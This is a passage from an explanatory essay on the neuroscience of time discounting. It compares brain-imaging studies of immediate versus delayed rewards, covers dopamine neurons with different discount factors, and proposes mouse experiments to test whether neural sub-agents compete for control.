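Two systems together could produce the same choices. Suppose one discounts every delay by δ, and the other responds only to immediate rewards and adds a quarter to their value. Today's $10 is then worth $12.50 and tomorrow's $11 is worth about $11, the same ratio as before. This is like the mind with two discount factors described earlier, except that the impatient sub-agent's factor is 0.

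McClure's group scanned 14 people while they chose between a smaller sum and a larger one at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the delays from none to six weeks. Each person received one of their chosen sums, selected at random. Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, instead looked for brain activity that matched how each person discounted delayed rewards.

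| | McClure's group | Kable and Glimcher |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A smaller sum, sometimes available that day, or a larger one later | A fixed sum now, or a sum whose size and delay varied |
| Comparison | Choices that included money that day, against choices between two delayed sums | Brain activity, against the value each person placed on the delayed sum |
| Main result | The ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex were more active when money was available that day | Activity in the same three areas followed the value of the delayed sum |
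| Interpretation | Separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards | One value signal, which includes each person's discounting |

McClure's group also found that areas towards the sides of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, further back, were active whatever the delay. When people could have money that day but chose the later sum, these areas were more active than the reward areas. When they chose the earlier sum instead, the two sets of areas were about equally active.

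Choices that include money today are usually more valuable, so some of the extra activity attributed to immediacy could have been an ordinary response to value. McClure's group tried to correct for this, but they assumed that everyone discounted by about 7.5% a week. At that rate, $20 in two weeks is worth about $17 today. For a participant who valued it at only $12, the correction would have been too small.

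Kable and Glimcher avoided this by estimating separately how much each person discounted delayed money. Suppose $40 in a month is worth $30 now to a patient person and $10 now to an impatient one. If the reward areas respond only to immediate money, the delayed $40 should have little effect on their activity in either person. If the areas represent the value that guides choice, the $40 should have a larger effect on their activity in the patient person. Kable and Glimcher's results fit the second prediction.

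Their results are strong evidence against a purely impatient system in those areas, but they do not show that the brain computes value only once. The same areas could be receiving a total that patient and impatient systems produced elsewhere. Every choice they offered between two sums included immediate money, so they could not use those choices to repeat the McClure group's test.

Later studies did not rule out either interpretation. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the earlier findings to thirsty people choosing between amounts of juice or water over delays of minutes. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, people considered rewards without choosing between them, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum did not differ between delays of 10 and 100 days. This fits a special response to immediate rewards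 better than a smooth decline in value, although participants might have ignored the difference in delay because they had no choice to make.

*Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* pooled experiments of this kind. The regions active when people chose the smaller, earlier reward largely overlapped with those that tracked subjective value. No region was consistently more active for patient choices, although the theory of separate systems predicts one. Diet studies described in *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* also favour a single signal, because the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seemed to combine how tasty a food was with how healthy it was. But the later studies haven't ruled out separate calculations that feed into this combined value.

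### A range of time horizons

Different parts of the striatum seem to predict rewards over a range of time horizons, so the choice between one system and two may be too simple. In 2004, Tanaka and colleagues used brain scans to map a gradient in the human striatum, from lower front parts involved in predicting immediate rewards to upper rear parts involved in predicting more distant ones. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals changed more quickly and reflected steeper discounting of future rewards towards the upper outer part of the striatum.

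The two gradients run in roughly opposite directions. This matters for the dispute about money because McClure's group placed the ventral (lower) striatum in the impatient system, whereas in rats it had the longest time horizon. The difference could come from the species, the tasks or the methods, since a scan measures blood flow rather than dopamine.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 individual dopamine neurons from eight mice. Each trial began with a green screen, followed 1.25 seconds later by one of four odours. Depending on the odour, water arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers measured how strongly each neuron responded just after the odour.

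The response generally weakened as the delay increased, but at different rates in different neurons. If the delay increased from 0.6 to 1.5 seconds, the response would fall by 62% in a neuron with a discount factor of 0.34 per second and by 26% in one with a factor of 0.72. An exponential curve fitted the neurons better than a hyperbolic one, so each neuron discounted at a roughly constant rate. Averaging many such neurons could still produce hyperbolic discounting in the whole animal, as averaging patient and impatient sub-agents did earlier.

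The mice also did a second task, in which dopamine activity changed more slowly. A neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other. Masset and colleagues conclude that the discount factor is probably a property of the cell rather than a response to a particular task.

### Recovering size and timing

A single value combines how large a reward is with when it will arrive. With a discount factor of 0.5, a value of 1.5 could mean 12 drops of water in three steps or 3 drops in one step. A second value, computed with a discount factor of 0.95, distinguishes the two because the 12 drops are then worth 10.29 and the 3 drops are worth 2.85.

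For a single reward of size R after t steps, the two values are

V₁ = γ₁ᵗR and V₂ = γ₂ᵗR

Dividing the second by the first removes R:

V₂/V₁ = (γ₂/γ₁)ᵗ

For the 12 drops, the ratio is 10.29/1.5 = 6.86. Since γ₂/γ₁ is 1.9, and 1.9³ is 6.86, the water will arrive in three steps. Dividing 1.5 by 0.5³ then gives the amount of water, 12 drops.

This also works partway through learning. If both values have reached half their final size, they are 0.75 and about 5.14. Their ratio is still 6.86, so the timing is correct even though the reward seems to be only 6 drops. The method requires both values to start from similar baselines and grow at similar rates.

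More rewards require more discount factors. If rewards r₀, r₁ and r₂ could arrive now, in one step and in two steps, then

V(γ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂

Three different discount factors give three equations, which are enough to find all three rewards. In principle, a brain with enough discount factors could reconstruct the expected reward at every future step. It could then discount those rewards in any way, including hyperbolically.

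But real neurons are noisy, and small errors in the values can cause large errors in the estimate of when a reward is due. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps only about 0.1% of its worth, so noise could easily hide it. Masset and colleagues used a method that limits this problem, and estimated from the mice's neurons when water was due. Their estimates were more accurate than when they assumed that every neuron had the same discount factor.

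In simulations, an agent on a track of 15 positions learned values with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. From those values, a separate network could determine the timing of a reward regardless of its size, and could calculate a hyperbolically discounted value. Systems with only one discount factor could not do this reliably.

In another study published in *Nature* in 2025, Sousa and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how they respond to the amount of reward. Together, these neurons could provide a map of when rewards are likely to arrive and how large they will be.

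### A richer description or a contest?

Neither study shows that neurons with different horizons compete for control. In the odour task, the mice did not choose between an early reward and a later one, so there was no choice in which short-horizon and long-horizon neurons could favour different options. In Masset and colleagues' simulations, the values form an "enriched state representation", a fuller description of the future that another network uses to decide what to do, so they never control behaviour directly.

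*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes a model closer to a set of sub-agents, with many "micro-agents" that each have their own discount factor, hypothesis about the state of the world and values for actions. Together the micro-agents discount hyperbolically, so both models could produce a range of discount factors in the brain and the same impatience in behaviour.

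Recordings during a real conflict could help show whether groups of neurons compete for control or contribute to a shared description. Suppose researchers measure the discount factors of a mouse's neurons and find one group at 0.5 and three at 0.95. The mouse then chooses between 10 drops now and 12 drops one step later. By the first group's discount factor, waiting is worth 4 drops less than taking the 10 now. By each of the others', it is worth 1.4 drops more, or 4.2 in total. The mouse should wait if its brain adds up all the groups' values, but take the 10 drops if the group with the most at stake gets control.

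Recordings should also show whether the groups compete. If the basal ganglia suppress the losing bids, the winning group's signals should grow before the mouse acts, while the other groups' signals fade. If the groups only represent the future, they should all continue to carry information about both options, whichever one the mouse picks. But evidence that the brain adds up the groups' signals would not rule out sub-agents, because sub-agents could also act by combining their preferences.

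Both theories predict that silencing the impatient neurons would make the mouse more patient, so that test would be less informative. Removing steeply discounted values from a total also makes the total fall more slowly with delay. A test with only one reward could be more useful. Suppose the mouse expects 12 drops in three steps, and researchers briefly halve the signal from the neurons with a discount factor of 0.5. The ratio of the two values doubles to 13.7, so a brain that timed rewards by this ratio would expect the water after about 4.1 steps. Halving the other signal instead would make it expect the water after about 1.9 steps.

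The mouse should therefore lick too late in the first case and too early in the second. If each group only bids for its favourite reward, weakening a bid should not shift the licking this way when there is no competing reward. The interference would have to be brief and come after training, because dopamine also affects learning and the brain might adjust to the altered signals. Researchers could try to target different horizons by interfering with dopamine in different parts of the striatum, guided by the gradient found in rats.

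To show that a group of neurons belongs to a sub-agent, researchers would also need to study the areas that learn from the group's dopamine signals. A sub-agent has its own values for actions, so it should be able to guide the mouse to a reward while they silence the areas serving other time horizons. If they then blocked the usual path, it should find another. A group that supplied only one number in a larger description could do neither alone.
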